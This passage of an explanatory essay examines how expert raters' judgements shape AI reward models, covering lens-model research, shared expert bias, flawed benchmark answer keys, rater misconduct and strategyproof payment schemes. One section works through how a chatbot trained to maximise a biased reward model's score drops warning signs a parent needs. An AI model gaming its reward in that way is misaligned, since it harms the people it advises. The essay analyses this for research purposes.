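The random weights came from an experiment by Dawes and Bernard Corrigan. For each task they built 10,000 formulas with random weights, constrained only so that each fact counted in the right direction. These did about as well as the models of the judges, and giving every fact the same weight did better. Dawes had already concluded in a research bulletin, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), that if random weights work as well as the judge's, the model's success is no evidence that the judge weighs things wisely. The experts' contribution was the list of facts and the direction in which each one counted. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a medical rubric worked about as well without its labels for essential and optional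 criteria.

### Why a model can beat the judge it imitates

The usual explanation relies on an equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, building on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. The judge can't see the outcome itself, only a set of cues, such as test scores. Both the outcome and the judgement depend on these cues, and the judge is accurate to the extent that they depend on them in the same way. The lens model equation reads:

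accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy is the correlation between the judge's judgements and the outcomes. Re, or predictability, is how well a formula based on the cues can predict the outcome. Rs, or consistency, is how well such a formula can predict her judgements. G, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the best formula for each, and it is high if the judge weighs the cues as she should. C covers any valid knowledge she has that the formulas miss, such as an informative combination of symptoms.

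Suppose a doctor's matching is 0.6, predictability is 0.8, her consistency is 0.75 and C is zero. Her accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.36. A model of her uses the same weights but never departs from them, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The best possible formula would have a matching of 1 and an accuracy of 0.8. The model therefore closes 0.12 of the 0.44 gap between the doctor and that formula. The other 0.32 remains because her weights are wrong, and collecting more of her judgements will not reduce it.

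The model also discards the extra knowledge that C measures. In this example the second part of the equation is C × 0.6 × 0.66, so the doctor would be as accurate as her model if C were 0.30 and more accurate if C were higher. Goldberg's psychologists had an average C of only 0.08. Their matching was 0.68, predictability 0.46 and consistency 0.77, which gives about 0.24 from the first part of the equation and 0.05 from the second. Their models gained slightly more accuracy by removing the inconsistency than they lost by discarding the extra knowledge.

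Calling Rs "consistency" is slightly misleading, because it measures only how well a weighted sum reproduces the judgements. A psychologist who diagnoses psychosis only when two particular scores are both high will have an Rs below 1 even if she applies this rule identically every time. Both occasion noise and stable habits that a weighted sum can't express therefore lower Rs. If those habits are mistaken, a simple model improves on the judge because it can't reproduce them.

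### How large the improvement is

Colin Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) argued that modelling would improve judgements "slightly" under almost any realistic conditions. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a larger review by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), covered 259 settings and almost 320,000 judgements. People's average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of models of them was 0.64. The published version (2008) covers 249 settings from 86 papers.

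Most of those settings were laboratory tasks, often with two or three cues and people who were still learning. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the models' accuracy from the lens equation rather than testing them on new cases, which would be a proper test. They found that modelling helped more when the judges were inexperienced. C averaged 0.17 in settings with experts and 0.03 in settings with novices, so experts seem to know more that a simple formula can't capture.

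Kaufmann and Wittmann therefore give a better idea of what to expect from professionals. They included only realistic tasks, 52 in all, and excluded studies that gave the judges feedback. The average gain from modelling was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices, 0.03 for experts (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10) and zero for medical tasks. The intervals for experts and novices overlap, so Kaufmann and Wittmann do not claim that expertise makes a difference. But a developer who hires doctors can't assume that a model of them will be more accurate than they are. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that such reviews underestimate the gain unless they correct for measurement error. With that correction, Kaufmann and Wittmann's figure rises to 0.23 on a subset of the tasks, but this is a statistical estimate of what better measurement would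 show, not an observed result.

Whether a model beats the expert it imitates can also depend on small technical choices. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74% right and the models of them 72%. In a review, Dawes called this the one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. But when Goldberg rescaled the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, 72% of the models beat their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone did better than both the officers and the models, classifying 80% of the firms correctly.

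Averaging several experts can help more than modelling one. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the correlation with the diagnoses was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a single psychologist. Fitting a model to the averaged ratings lowered the correlation to 0.33, since averaging had left little inconsistency to remove. Averaging requires every expert to judge every case. A reward model is a compromise that needs fewer judgments, because it can learn from many experts who each judged different answers.

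### What averaging and modelling leave behind

Goldberg's figures also show that neither method removes the mistakes experts share. Averaging the 29 psychologists raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89, but matching only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each psychologist had made different mistakes in weighing the test scores, averaging would have largely cancelled them out and matching would have approached 1. Most of them evidently made the same mistakes. The best weights would have given a correlation of 0.46, but the model of the averaged psychologist reached only 0.33.

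Shared bias is an error that most members of a profession make in the same direction. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of several judges will reproduce the misconceptions they share.

A shared bias matters more to a developer when the profession ignores a cue or reads it in the wrong direction than when it misjudges how important the cue is. For example, an outcome might depend on two unrelated cues, the first twice as important as the second. If the profession reverses their importance, the correlation between its formula and the right one is still 0.80, which is why random weights did so well. If it ignores the more important cue, the correlation falls to 0.45. If it weighs both cues correctly but reads the more important one in the wrong direction, the correlation is −0.60.

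In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded nine features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each patient had survived. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with survival, but a formula that weighted the pathologists' recorded features by their relationship to survival did predict it.

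Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from modelling these pathologists' severity ratings at −0.01. Applying the pathologists' judgment more consistently didn't help, because the useful knowledge was in the features and almost none of it was in the ratings. The equivalent for a reward model would be to have experts check individual criteria, as in a rubric, and to set the weights using outcomes instead of asking the experts for them.

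### Labels from experts and labels from outcomes

More recent research has tested the same idea on images. Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on a scale that John Kellgren and John Lawrence introduced in 1957. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, which might suggest that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain, instead of a radiologist's grade, using knee X-rays from a study of more than 4,000 people.

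The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the grading scale omits. A network trained on the radiologists' grades could have matched them perfectly while ignoring those signs. Adding more radiologists would not have helped, because they all use the same scale. The study doesn't establish that the signs cause the pain, and identifying them would take further work. Reported pain is also an imperfect measure, but it comes from the person the treatment is supposed to help.

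Some data that look like outcomes are actually records of decisions. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (2017) used hospital records to predict which emergency patients would soon have a stroke. The strongest predictors included an earlier stroke, as expected, but also accidental injuries, sinusitis and colon cancer screening, which don't cause strokes. A stroke appears in the records only if the patient seeks care, a doctor orders tests and someone enters the diagnosis. People who see doctors for sinusitis are more likely to have a stroke recorded, so the model had partly learned to predict who uses medical care.

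In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) studied testing for heart attacks in emergency departments. They trained a model on the test results, not on doctors' decisions to order tests. When they compared the model's predictions with those decisions, they found that doctors tested many patients who were very unlikely to benefit and failed to test others at high risk. A model trained to predict whom doctors would test would have reproduced both errors.

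Training a model on outcomes has its own problem, because decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied how New York City judges decide whether to release or jail defendants awaiting trial. The researchers trained a model to predict the main concern, whether a defendant will return to court, but only released defendants can fail to appear. If judges jail people for good reasons that are missing from the files, such as threatening behaviour in the courtroom, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk posed by those who were jailed.

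Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using differences in leniency between judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the researchers can have the model choose ten more people to detain from among the lenient judge's 90. They know the outcomes for the remaining 80, since all of them were released, and can compare these with the outcomes for the strict judge's 80. In a broader simulation, they estimated that their model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here includes failing to appear in court. Judges may reasonably care about other things, such as whether a defendant has children to look after, and a model trained on a single outcome gives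 those no weight.

Medical advice from a chatbot has the same difficulty. If a parent follows advice to drive to the emergency department, nobody finds out whether the child would have recovered at home. Developers can't replace expert labels with outcomes because most conversations leave no record of what happened next, but they can collect outcomes for a small sample and check whether the experts' preferred answers led to better results.

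### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Some professions have more shared bias than others, and it would help to know in advance which ones. Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying how firefighters make good decisions under pressure. Despite starting on opposite sides, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. How confident the expert feels is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is sound.

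Firefighters and chess players meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, because their environment is too irregular for experience to teach them much. A professional can also be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. An emergency doctor who gives a drug to raise a patient's blood pressure sees within minutes whether it worked, but if she sends a patient home, she may never learn that he went to another hospital two days later.

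Weather forecasters are a good test because they find out every day whether they were right. Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection includes a study in which two experts and two students forecast temperature and rainfall. Models of the forecasters were no more accurate than the forecasters themselves on any of the four tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth cite the same study as an example of extremely accurate judgement, so the models had little inconsistency to remove.

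Feedback may be less effective than Kahneman and Klein suggest. In Karelaia and Hogarth's review, telling people the outcome after each judgement did not measurably improve their learning, but telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did. Experts were more consistent than novices once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks, but they did not weight the cues more accurately. This suggests that experience can make people apply their rules more consistently without improving the rules. But the average learning experiment had only about 100 trials, and people learn very little from a single outcome in an uncertain environment. A doctor with 20 years of practice has seen far more cases, and people did learn more in the review's field studies than in its laboratory ones.

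The paediatrician's single click on answer A to the fever question combines two judgements, which the two conditions help to separate. She has probably learned from experience which symptoms mean that a child needs a hospital, at least for children who stayed in her care. She has had much less opportunity to learn how an anxious stranger reacts to a written answer at night, and her clinical training does not support that judgement. A developer could ask about the two separately, relying on her for medical accuracy and testing the wording on parents.

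### Errors in experts' answer keys

These problems also affect questions with definite answers. AI companies pay experts to write difficult exam questions and answers, which they use to train models and measure progress. The answers are still expert judgements, and several audits have found many of them to be wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of about 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked its text-only chemistry and biology questions with an AI system that searches the scientific literature, and had human experts check a sample. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's organisers later reviewed similar subjects themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Even the lower figure would cause problems for a developer who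 treated the answers as certain.

The way the organisers selected questions probably contributed. They accepted only questions that leading AI models had answered differently from the question's author. Suppose that experts write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong, and that an AI model knows the right answer 80% of the time. The model fails 190 of the 950 questions with correct answer keys. It also appears to fail nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, because a right answer to those counts as an error. About 21% of the questions that pass the filter therefore have wrong keys, although the experts erred on only 5%. If the model knew the right answer 95% of the time, the figure would be 51%, so the share of wrong keys rises as models improve.

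Mathematics has clearer standards of correctness than biology, but its test writers also make errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An error can be in a problem's wording or in its answer, so 42% is not the rate of wrong answers.

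Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain how specialists in such an exact subject could make so many errors. Mathematicians normally get feedback from colleagues who read their proofs, but few colleagues see a test problem because it has to stay secret to keep it out of AI models' training data. Developers who use questions with known answers to check experts' reliability should therefore have other experts solve those questions independently first. Otherwise, they will mark down an expert who correctly disagrees with the answer key.

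### From a few weights to billions

Some conclusions from the research on bootstrapping still apply to large reward models, although that research used models with a handful of weights and a large reward model has billions. Like Goldberg's models, a reward model learns the experts' shared mistakes, but it can also average out lapses that have nothing to do with the case. Kleinberg and colleagues provide evidence that this works beyond simple formulas. They used a flexible machine-learning method to predict the bail judges' decisions, and found that following the predictions would have produced better results than following the judges. Part of that gain may have come from averaging across judges rather than from removing each judge's own inconsistency.

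Unlike Goldberg's simple models, a large reward model can learn that two symptoms are dangerous only in combination, so it loses less of the valid knowledge that C represents. But Goldberg's models improved on the judges partly because they couldn't learn the judges' odd habits. A large model can learn that a certain doctor marks down answers containing a particular phrase, and with too few examples it can even memorise individual mistakes. Goldberg had 861 ratings from each psychologist to estimate 11 weights, a far higher ratio than any developer has.

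In the older studies, experts or researchers chose a few relevant facts as cues and knew whether a higher value of each was better or worse. Dawes thought this choice was the experts' main contribution. A reward model instead learns its cues from the text of the answers, and it can learn irrelevant ones, such as length, that correlate with the experts' preferences. The reassuring results for random weights therefore don't transfer, because they assume that somebody has already selected the right cues.

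Optimisation makes the biggest difference. Goldberg's patients did not change their test answers to suit his formula, but training changes a chatbot's answers to raise the reward model's scores. Suppose an answer about fever has room for ten sentences, each either describing a warning sign or explaining home care. A sentence about warning signs is worth 2 to the parent and one about home care is worth 1, but paediatricians share a bias and value them the other way round. On ordinary answers, where the amounts of the two vary independently and equally, scores from a reward model trained on their ratings would have a correlation of 0.80 with the true benefit, which is excellent by the standards of the bootstrapping studies. But a chatbot trained to maximise those scores would write ten sentences about home care and none about warning signs, giving the parent a benefit of 10 when 20 was possible.

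## Whether expert raters report honestly

The paediatricians who overvalued home care reported what they believed. Other raters may not report honestly, and some may lack the qualifications they claim. Most of the public evidence comes from journalists' interviews, leaked documents and lawsuits. It shows that some raters misreport, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate how common any form of misconduct is.

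### False credentials

The worst reported case is Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that worked on Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, describes internal documents and interviews that Inc. magazine obtained. Google's projects often called for advanced degrees, but a former manager told Inc. that nobody checked whether contributors had them. Contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT, and many still got paid. Some whom Scale AI caught disguised their location to get back in. The manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one batch.

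Scale AI disputes the story and told Inc. that its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. The documents describe only what contributors submitted, so they don't show whether any spam reached Google.

Mercor's screening looks stricter. According to El Cronista, applicants are interviewed by an AI system, take skills tests for the particular project and complete practical exercises. When Tasha Kozak, the school social worker, described a case she had handled, the interviewer asked for more about the parent, much as her human supervisors would. Such questions test competence better than a diploma does, but they don't show that the person who passed the interview is the one who later does the rating.

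Scale AI tries to close that gap by having contributors to its Outlier platform film their faces and upload identity documents. The Austrian privacy group noyb and its partners have filed complaints in four European countries, arguing that these biometric checks are disproportionate. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* reports that they also object to trackers from companies such as TikTok and Facebook, which they say transmit a worker's IP address and current page every few seconds. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded, saying that contributors consent and that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and pay people correctly. That is a plausible defence of the face scans, but it doesn't explain why detecting impostors would require advertising trackers. According to taz's *Beschwerde von Datenschutz-NGOs*, the authorities are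 expected to take at least several months to reach a result.

### Haste

Hourly pay alone gives an expert no reason to hurry, but data firms also set time limits to avoid paying for slow work, and these limits put experts under pressure. The feature in 凤凰网, a Chinese version of an article by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Almost all of them said that as a project went on, the demands grew, the time limits got shorter and the pay fell. One retail expert's limit for each task dropped from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

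Chris, a television writer, noticed that colleagues who said in the project's chat that they had exceeded the time limit were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching off the timer while he read instructions, and if he ran out of time, he finished the task unpaid. An expert who does this on a five-hour task with a limit of three and a half hours goes unpaid for 30% of her time. Her records will also show only three and a half hours of work, so the limit will seem long enough.

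An expert who won't work beyond her paid time has to skip part of the task. Checking a drug dose takes time, but she can see at a glance whether an answer is clear and well organised. Rushed experts may therefore reward the same qualities as raters without medical training, which would defeat the purpose of hiring experts. None of this reporting measures whether they do.

Workers have made similar complaints in court. The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) describes a proposed class action in which a contractor for Surge AI alleged that the firm made raters do unpaid training and docked their pay when they missed near-impossible time limits. Surge AI did not respond to the newspaper, and the allegations are not court findings.

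### Ratings written with another AI system

Data firms sell human judgement, so they forbid raters to use AI. But a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that the firm had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. One said that people used AI "all the time" and regularly lost their work for it. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of the work.

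Time pressure seems to be one cause of dishonesty. When the retail expert's time limit fell to three and a half hours, she turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a question they couldn't answer. She then asked a different chatbot whether the question sounded like AI, and had the chatbot rewrite it if it did.

If experts submit a chatbot's opinions as their own, the harm depends on what the experts were supposed to add. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, rubrics written by a language model that had a good reference answer worked about as well as rubrics written by physicians. But a developer who wants model-written rubrics can generate them directly for far less than $100 an hour. A developer who pays doctors and unknowingly gets a chatbot's opinions overpays, and will also treat those opinions as independent evidence that the chatbot's answers are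 good.

Raters who paste every answer into the same chatbot would look reliable on the usual checks. Two such raters will agree with each other almost perfectly, and each will probably also pass a repeat test. The Dawid–Skene method may then give more weight to their ratings than to those of a doctor who reads the answers herself.

### Monitoring and disputed accusations

Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software. Insightful, which supplies the software, claims in its marketing that it detects "intentional abuse" by Mercor's contractors. Chris told Dzieza that the software recorded what he did on his computer and that he could lose pay for time it classified as unproductive. But Chris read his instructions and the retail expert consulted chatbots while the software was switched off, so it could not record either activity.

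Human reviewers also check OpenAI projects for contractors who use AI, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. The reviewers are not allowed to use detection software, because it is unreliable. Supervisors on the Bulba programme had received the opposite advice. The OpenAI reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and unusually fast work. Checking for speed puts an honest expert in a difficult position, because she can also lose her place for being slow.

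The document tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the rater, because an explanation would help cheats hide. An explanation would also help an honest rater defend herself. Dagens PS cites a worker who wrote on the review site Trustpilot that a platform had closed the worker's account over alleged cheating and left $3,000 of work unpaid. The worker denies cheating, and the published details aren't enough to tell who is right. Mercor says it removes people only after confirming that they used AI, but it doesn't say what counts as confirmation.

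Even a fairly accurate reviewer can accuse many innocent people if few raters cheat. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 raters cheat by using AI, and that reviewers catch 80% of them but wrongly accuse 5% of the others. The reviewers will catch 400 cheaters and accuse 475 innocent raters, so more than half of the accused will be innocent. If 30% of raters cheated, only about 13% of the accused would be innocent.

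Nobody can say which of these cases is closer to the truth, because the firms publish neither the number of people they remove nor the error rate of their checks. A developer could estimate how common cheating is by choosing 100 ratings at random and asking the expert who gave each one to explain it in a short video call. If three experts couldn't, the estimate would be 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 9%. This would miss experts who cheated and then read the answer before the call, but it would be better than counting only the people reviewers happened to suspect.

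### Work from past employers

Developers can ask experts for samples of real work instead of opinions. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* cites a Wired report that OpenAI and the data firm Handshake asked contractors for actual files from past or current jobs, along with the original requests. OpenAI provided a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help contractors remove private and proprietary information.

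A genuine file is harder to fake than an opinion, and it suggests that the contractor has done the job. But the file may belong to a former employer or describe a client. The contractor decides what to remove and has a reason to remove little, because a spreadsheet without its figures or a contract without its terms is less useful for training. A lawyer who takes confidentiality seriously may have nothing to submit. Requests for such files could therefore favour the professionals who are least careful with other people's secrets.

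A contractor also can't be sure that a file she sends will stay private. El Cronista reports that a data leak at Mercor raised doubts about how the company handled confidential information, and that Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely.

Experts and the firms that hire them can also disagree about who owns the experts' work. Laura Kittel, an academic, read her Mercor contract as giving a client free use of her past and future papers. She asked for a change, and the firm's AI assistant replied that it couldn't amend the contract. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that the terms cover only material a worker chooses to use in a project.

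### Agreeing with the reviewer

A contractor whose next assignment depends on a reviewer has a reason to give the rating the reviewer expects. The published accounts describe people who were afraid to stand out. Scale AI contractors, for instance, alleged in a lawsuit reported by the Los Angeles Times that the firm removed workers from its chat after they questioned their pay. No one in these accounts admits to changing a judgement to match a reviewer's expectations.

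This kind of conformity would be hard to detect because it increases agreement between raters. If 60% of psychiatrists think an answer is acceptable and 40% do not, two chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. If they all know which view the reviewers hold and report that view, they will agree 100% of the time. A developer would then conclude that psychiatrists have reached a consensus on a question that divides them almost evenly.

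Some projects may encourage experts to grade too harshly. According to 凤凰网, AI companies sometimes want only questions that their models can't yet answer, so workers have to write questions that make the model fail. An expert who has spent three hours on a question and then sees the model answer it reasonably has an incentive to mark the answer wrong or add an unreasonable criterion. Many of these cases would be exposed if a second expert, whose pay didn't depend on the model failing, also answered the question.

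### Leniency towards the client

An expert can also favour the side that pays her without realising it. The best evidence comes from American courts, where the prosecution and the defence each hire their own psychologists. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. The researchers led some of these experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence.

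Real trials can't isolate this effect because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that the researchers therefore recruited experienced practitioners by offering free training, and did not tell them that the consultation was part of an experiment. Big Think reports that all the practitioners scored the same four files, using one standard checklist for psychopathy and another for the risk that a sex offender will reoffend.

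Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, with a difference that large a prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

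The experts' bias did not necessarily mean they were lying. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* attributes it partly to feeling part of a team and partly to tunnel vision, in which experts emphasise the evidence that suits their side. Deliberate partisanship would break the profession's guidelines, but asking experts to be objective may not prevent unconscious partisanship. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and consider willpower and introspection possible remedies.

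Selection can add to the bias. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. The table shows how strongly the psychologists, grouped by their answers, supported the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Would accept cases from | Psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
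|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 140 | 3.33 |
| The court only | 6 | 3.24 |
| Nobody | 42 | 2.69 |
| The defence, or the defence and the court | 18 | 2.04 |
| The prosecution, or the prosecution and the court | 0 | – |

Opponents of the death penalty were more likely to refuse every case or to work only against the prosecution. Something similar could happen in AI training. If doctors who think chatbots shouldn't give medical advice decline to rate that advice, the doctors who do rate it will be more favourable to medical chatbots than the profession is. Surveying those who decline would show how large the difference is.

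The experiment by Murrie and colleagues applies less directly to ordinary rating work. Their experts knew which side had hired them and what it wanted, whereas many AI raters don't know who the client is, and the client usually wants accurate ratings. Some raters do know, such as a lawyer who told the Wall Street Journal that a Mercor project of hers was for OpenAI. The experiment is more relevant when a company hires experts to judge whether its own product is safe, because the company will want a favourable result and no opposing side has its own experts.

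Hiding the source of an answer prevents favouritism better than telling experts to be fair. In OpenAI's GDPval test, professionals compared work without being told who or what had produced it. This keeps experts from favouring one company's model over another's, as long as they don't recognise the writing style. It doesn't keep them from giving ratings they think will please the company that pays for the study.

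### Ratings that aim to change the result

Some raters care about what the AI system will do after training. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, which is probably right for a large project. If 1% of comparisons are reversed, a true gap of one point between two answers shrinks only to 0.98. But on a rare topic with only five raters, one who always reversed her choices would affect 20% of the comparisons and nearly halve the gap.

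An expert who wants to win a particular argument can do so more effectively by exaggerating than by sabotage. Suppose three psychiatrists think an answer deserves a 2, a 3 and a 4, and the developer takes the mean, 3. The third psychiatrist can raise it to 3.33 by reporting 5. If the first responds by reporting 1, the mean returns to 3, but the scores now range from 1 to 5 instead of from 2 to 4, so the developer sees much more disagreement than there is.

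The median of 2, 3 and 4 is also 3, and it stays at 3 if the third psychiatrist reports 5 instead of 4. She could change it only by reporting less than 3, which would move it further from 4. She therefore can't do better than reporting honestly, provided that she cares only about how close the final score is to her own.

Comparisons can be manipulated as well. In the earlier example of a feverish child, 60% of paediatricians prefer home care, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks calling a nurse first, with an average win rate of 70% against 60% for home care. If half of this majority falsely report that the emergency department is better than calling a nurse, the average for calling a nurse falls to 55% and home care comes first. Just over a third would be enough. The data would then contain many votes for sending the child to hospital instead of calling a nurse, although no paediatrician in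 the example prefers that.

To do this, experts would have to know what their colleagues think and how the developer combines the ratings. An anonymous contractor among thousands knows neither, but members of a small panel who together write a rubric for responses to suicidal users may know both, and they may care a great deal about the result.

### Training methods that discourage strategy

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who report false preferences to steer the trained system towards what they want. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can do better than by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. They prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single rater can in the worst case make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad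 by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, including herself.

The paper proves that a fully strategyproof method with k raters can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the average benefit that the best possible system would provide, which is a third with three raters and 2% with 50. The proof builds on a theorem about voting by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. In this setting, a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. If it follows one rater, the others may get nothing they value.

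These are worst cases, and the paper avoids them by restricting the problem. Each rater's preferences must be a weighted sum of known features, such as how cautious and how detailed an answer is. The trained system must also be able to change each feature without affecting the others. The method estimates each rater's weights from her own comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the system that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain.

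The restrictions help because they turn one complicated decision into several simple ones. If the benefit always rises or always falls with caution, an expert wants either as much caution as possible or as little as possible. The median weight then works like a majority vote between two options, and no expert can gain by voting for the option she likes less.

Real answers rarely meet these conditions. A list of warning signs makes an answer longer, so a developer can't adjust detail and brevity separately. Most experts also want a moderate amount of caution.

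The method also needs a lot of data from every expert. Because it estimates the weights from limited data, honest reporting is only approximately an expert's best strategy, and the guaranteed limit on how much an expert can gain by lying halves only when each expert makes four times as many comparisons. Part of the guaranteed limit on the system's shortfall grows with the number of experts. If the panel doubles, each expert must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant, so the panel must make eight times as many in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that the raters are representative of the people the system will serve, but doctors are not representative of patients.

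### Paying for honesty without knowing the truth

Developers could instead pay experts in a way that rewards honest ratings. This is easy when the correct answer later becomes known, as with weather forecasts. When it doesn't, developers can use peer prediction methods, which base each expert's pay on how her ratings relate to those of another expert who judged the same answers.

Paying two experts whenever their ratings match doesn't work, because both can mark every answer "safe" without reading it. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proof that when two people each give one yes-or-no judgement, a scheme of this kind always lets them earn more from uninformative answers than from honest ones, so even honest experts could learn to lie.

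In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a payment rule that compares experts' ratings across many questions. Suppose the developer pays each of two experts $10 when they give the same rating to the same answer, and deducts $10 when their ratings of two different answers match. Half of the answers are safe, and each expert who reads carefully is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Their ratings match 68% of the time on the same answer and 50% of the time on different answers, so each earns an average of $6.80 − $5.00 = $1.80. If both mark everything "safe", their ratings always match, so the deduction cancels the payment and they earn nothing. The deduction works like the correction for chance in kappa.

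Chatbots undermine this scheme. If both experts paste the answers into the same chatbot, and it calls half of them safe, their ratings match every time on the same answer and half the time on different ones. They earn $5.00 each, nearly three times as much as honest experts. The scheme rewards raters for any information they have in common, and they can now get that from a chatbot with less effort than from reading the answers carefully.

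Peer prediction also assumes that an expert's own opinion is a good clue to her colleagues' opinions. A doctor who knows that most doctors still use an outdated dose can expect to earn more by endorsing that dose than by giving her own opinion.

The experimental evidence is discouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a test by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues (2014), who had online workers play a very simple peer-prediction game and showed them what they could earn. The workers soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, and they were more truthful when they had no incentive to be. But answering truthfully took no effort in this game, so the experiment doesn't show whether such payments would make a tired doctor read more carefully.

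Theories of peer prediction usually assume that an expert's satisfaction rises in proportion to her score. A contractor who loses her work if her score drops below a threshold also cares about staying above it. Suppose that honest ratings earn her 3 points with a probability of 60% and nothing otherwise, while evasive ratings always earn 1 point. Honest ratings have the higher average, 1.8 points, but they also carry a 40% risk of removal if the firm removes anyone who scores below 1.

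Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore propose a stricter standard, under which an honest expert should be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given threshold. They find that no existing method naturally meets this standard without strong assumptions, and they offer a new one that provably meets it for ratings with two options, such as safe and unsafe.

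A developer who can establish the correct rating for a few answers has a simpler option, which is to mix those answers in with the rest and pay experts for rating them accurately. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) has the subtitle "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". Suppose careful reading raises an expert's accuracy from 50% to 90%, but skipping it saves her effort she values at $4 per answer. If one answer in ten is a check, she needs a bonus of at least $4 / (0.1 × 0.4) = $100 for each check she gets right. The threat of losing future work could replace much of that bonus. But the checks have to look like the other answers, or she will read carefully only when she recognises one.

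## Whether professional expertise settles what is right

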